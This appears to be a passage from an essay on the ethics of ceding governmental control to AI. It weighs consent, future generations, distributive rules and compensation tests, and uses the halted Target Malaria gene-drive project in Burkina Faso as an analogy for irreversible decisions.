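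Voters may also approve each step of the exchange without ever getting a vote on the whole. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI system do one job well and then give it another, each time through a normal democratic process. A parliament could guard against this by linking consent to the yearly shutdown exercise described earlier. If the exercise showed that the ministry could no longer switch the system off without serious harm, the law could require it to rebuild its backup or win a referendum before expanding the system's role.

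### People who are not yet born

Future people cannot vote on whether to cede control to AI. About 130 million children are born each year, so in a little more than 60 years, more people would have been born under AI rule than were alive when it began. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that no generation may bind the next, and calculated that laws should lapse after 19 years.

Supporters of ceding control can reply that future people would also inherit the wealth. If people today refuse, future people may be born poor or on a hotter planet, and they cannot consent to that either. Every large decision affects people who had no part in it, so their lack of consent cannot be a reason to reject only one of the options.

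Keeping control would also preserve the option value described earlier, because future people could still cede control if they wanted the benefits. That counts for less when waiting also causes permanent harm. Children who die of hunger in the meantime never get to make that choice, and no later generation can quickly undo a century of warming.

### When the poorest gain most

In the earlier example, a billion poor people would each gain 40 units of welfare a year from ceding control, while all eight billion people would lose *w* units by losing self-government. Counting the poorest double, as in that calculation, is a form of *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is.

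A different approach, which draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, compares the strongest objection that any one person has to each option, rather than adding up gains and losses. A poor person misses out on 40 − *w* if people keep control, and a comfortable person loses *w* if they give it up, so the poor person's objection is stronger as long as *w* is below 20.

| How to count | Ceding control is justified if *w* is below |
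|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 5 |
| The poorest count double | 9 |
| Compare the strongest individual objections | 20 |
| Only the poorest matter | 40 |

The choice of rule changes the limit eightfold and also changes how much future generations matter. Adding up their losses lowered the limit to 0.5 in the earlier example, where people would have escaped poverty anyway and AI only made it happen thirty years sooner. Comparing individual objections avoids this effect, because a million people who each lose *w* have no stronger objection than one person who does.

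All four limits depend on the assumption that rich countries would otherwise leave the billion in poverty. Transfers from those countries would be better than ceding control under every rule in the table, provided the payments harmed each comfortable person less than losing self-government would.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose each of the billion poor people gains $3,000 a year beyond what they would want for their own loss of self-government. That totals $3 trillion, about $430 for each of the other seven billion people. If those people gain nothing else from AI, the exchange passes only if they would accept less than $430 a year on average for their loss. Americans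 in the eight-country survey wanted their income to rise by about 125% of average income to make up for losing free elections.

The test requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. If they don't, the mere possibility of compensation gives the losers little reason to accept the change. If they promise to, the promise has to hold for as long as the loss lasts, and people who have ceded control cannot make the system keep it.

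Control also differs from most things people lose, because money cannot buy it back. A family that loses its farm to a dam can use the compensation to buy another farm, but citizens who had ceded control could not buy another government that answered to them. Some would refuse any sum, and one refusal is enough to make the exchange fail. But if people had already ceded control and wanted it back, parents whose children depended on the AI's help might likewise refuse any sum. The test would then block both ceding control and taking it back, so it would favour whatever arrangement people already had.

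### Asking a village about mosquitoes

Malaria researchers face a smaller version of this choice. They hope to use a *gene drive*, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, against the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Africa bore 95% of the burden, and about three-quarters of those who died there were children under five.

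A mosquito normally passes a particular gene to half its offspring. In The Conversation's *Genetically modified mosquitoes and malaria in Africa*, the Burkinabè scientist Abdoulaye Diabaté explains that a gene drive could raise this to 99%. If each pair of mosquitoes leaves two surviving offspring, a rare ordinary gene stays rare, but the number of mosquitoes carrying a gene drive nearly doubles every generation. After ten generations it could be about 900 times as high, ignoring any harm the gene does to its carriers. Because the gene would spread on its own, health workers would not have to repeat a campaign every year, but the change would also be hard to reverse or to keep within one country.

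Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito. Target Malaria, the project Diabaté works for, hopes to begin field trials by 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive* (2026). The project started with modified mosquitoes that carry no gene drive, partly to learn how to ask for permission.

In July 2019 the project released about 6,400 sterile males in Bana, a village of some 130 family compounds in Burkina Faso. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes the preparations. Researchers held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions, some with young people and ethnic minorities. The villagers valued a spoken promise and the researchers needed written evidence, so they had to agree on how to record the decision. An internal audit then used 49 criteria, including whether villagers could explain the release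 in their own words. Target Malaria says that villages in Burkina Faso chose to have a group of representatives sign the agreement for everyone.

The project asks for individual consent before collecting mosquitoes in someone's home, but not before a release. *Procedural legitimacy*, a paper from the project, accepts that people who disagree cannot opt out, since the mosquitoes will fly past their houses too. It also notes that official guidance doesn't define who belongs to the "community" or how much dissent is acceptable. With a gene drive, the affected community could include people in several countries.

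Moloo (2018) criticised the project for speaking of "engagement" and "community acceptance" instead of consent. She argued that asking everyone is essential for the same reason that it is hard. Taken literally, that would let one villager veto a measure that might save the neighbours' children. But she has a point about who decides when consultation is finished, because the project both designed and audited the process. Think Global Health proposes that independent African-led groups run future trials, with developers supplying the mosquitoes but not judging the results.

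### How Burkina Faso's government ended the project

In 2025 the project moved on to fertile males that father mostly sons, which do not bite. These males carried no gene drive either. The biosafety and environmental agencies and an ethics committee gave their approval in July, and the villages involved agreed, according to Target Malaria. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that researchers released about 16,000 of the insects in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August.

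A week later the authorities suspended the project, and on 22 August the government announced that it had shut the project down. According to Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, officials sealed the laboratories, ordered all samples destroyed and had the released males killed with insecticide. The ministry's announcement gave no clear reasons. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, which relays a later report, mentions biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty.

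The villages and the regulators had said yes, but the government said no. *Articulating ethical principles guiding Target Malaria's engagement strategy* sets out the project's aim that affected communities should decide "if, how, and when" it goes ahead. A government can reasonably answer that mosquitoes fly between villages, so the decision affects more than one village. But this government took power in a military coup in 2022, so Burkina Faso's voters had not authorised it to speak for them.

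Whoever was right, the government could still act on its decision because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. If a gene drive had already spread across West Africa, spraying one village would do little to stop it. Ceding control to AI would be like releasing a gene drive, because a later government could do nothing if it found that voters had agreed on the basis of false promises.

### Who speaks for the poor?

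People on every side of the mosquito dispute claim to speak for those at risk. Diabaté nearly died of malaria when he was three and lost two cousins to it. In Reuters' *Scientists release sterile mosquitoes in Burkina to fight malaria*, a village chief hopes the project will reduce a disease that "kills our sons and daughters", while the activist Ali Tapsoba refuses to let his compatriots be "guinea pigs". In a letter in the African Centre for Biodiversity's *Do Not Betray Africa On SynBio And Gene Drives*, more than 20 African groups, including farmers' organisations, said that the Nigerian and South African delegates who had spoken for Africa at UN biodiversity talks did not represent them.

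Inf'OGM's *Burkina Faso*, which is hostile to the project, reports that an African Union agency in favour of gene drives received $2.35 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds Target Malaria. The payment weakens the agency's claim to speak independently for Africans, though it doesn't show that the agency is wrong. AI companies that cite the needs of the poor deserve similar caution, since they sell AI.

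A rich government might argue that poor people will stay poor unless AI takes control. If they will stay poor partly because that government refuses to send money or share medicines, it cannot use their poverty to justify ending everyone's self-government. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who makes a similar argument. The kidnapper says that children should be with their parents, that this child will return only if the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. Each step may be true, but the kidnapper makes the second one true by refusing to return the child without payment.

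Outsiders have claimed before to know what is good for poor countries. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company, thought despotism was legitimate for peoples he considered "barbarians" if it improved them. A foreign company offering a poor country a wise AI ruler would make much the same argument. The best protection is for the people concerned to decide, through representatives they can remove, and to be able to reverse their decision.

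Comfortable people who refuse the exchange may also be imposing their choice on others. Think Global Health observes that campaigners often vividly describe the risks of using gene drives but not the risks of doing nothing. Whether a refusal is an imposition depends on whose control would be given up. If a poor country wanted to cede control over its own welfare system without affecting anyone else, a veto by voters in rich countries would impose their values on people who would have to live with the consequences. If the exchange required everyone to give up control, those voters would be refusing to give up their own, though they would still owe the poor an answer about what they would do instead.

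The poor have a stronger complaint in the case of climate change, because a rich country that keeps the power to overrule an AI system's carbon tax, and uses that power to go on polluting, harms them rather than just withholding a benefit. They never agreed to the pollution and have no vote in that country's elections.
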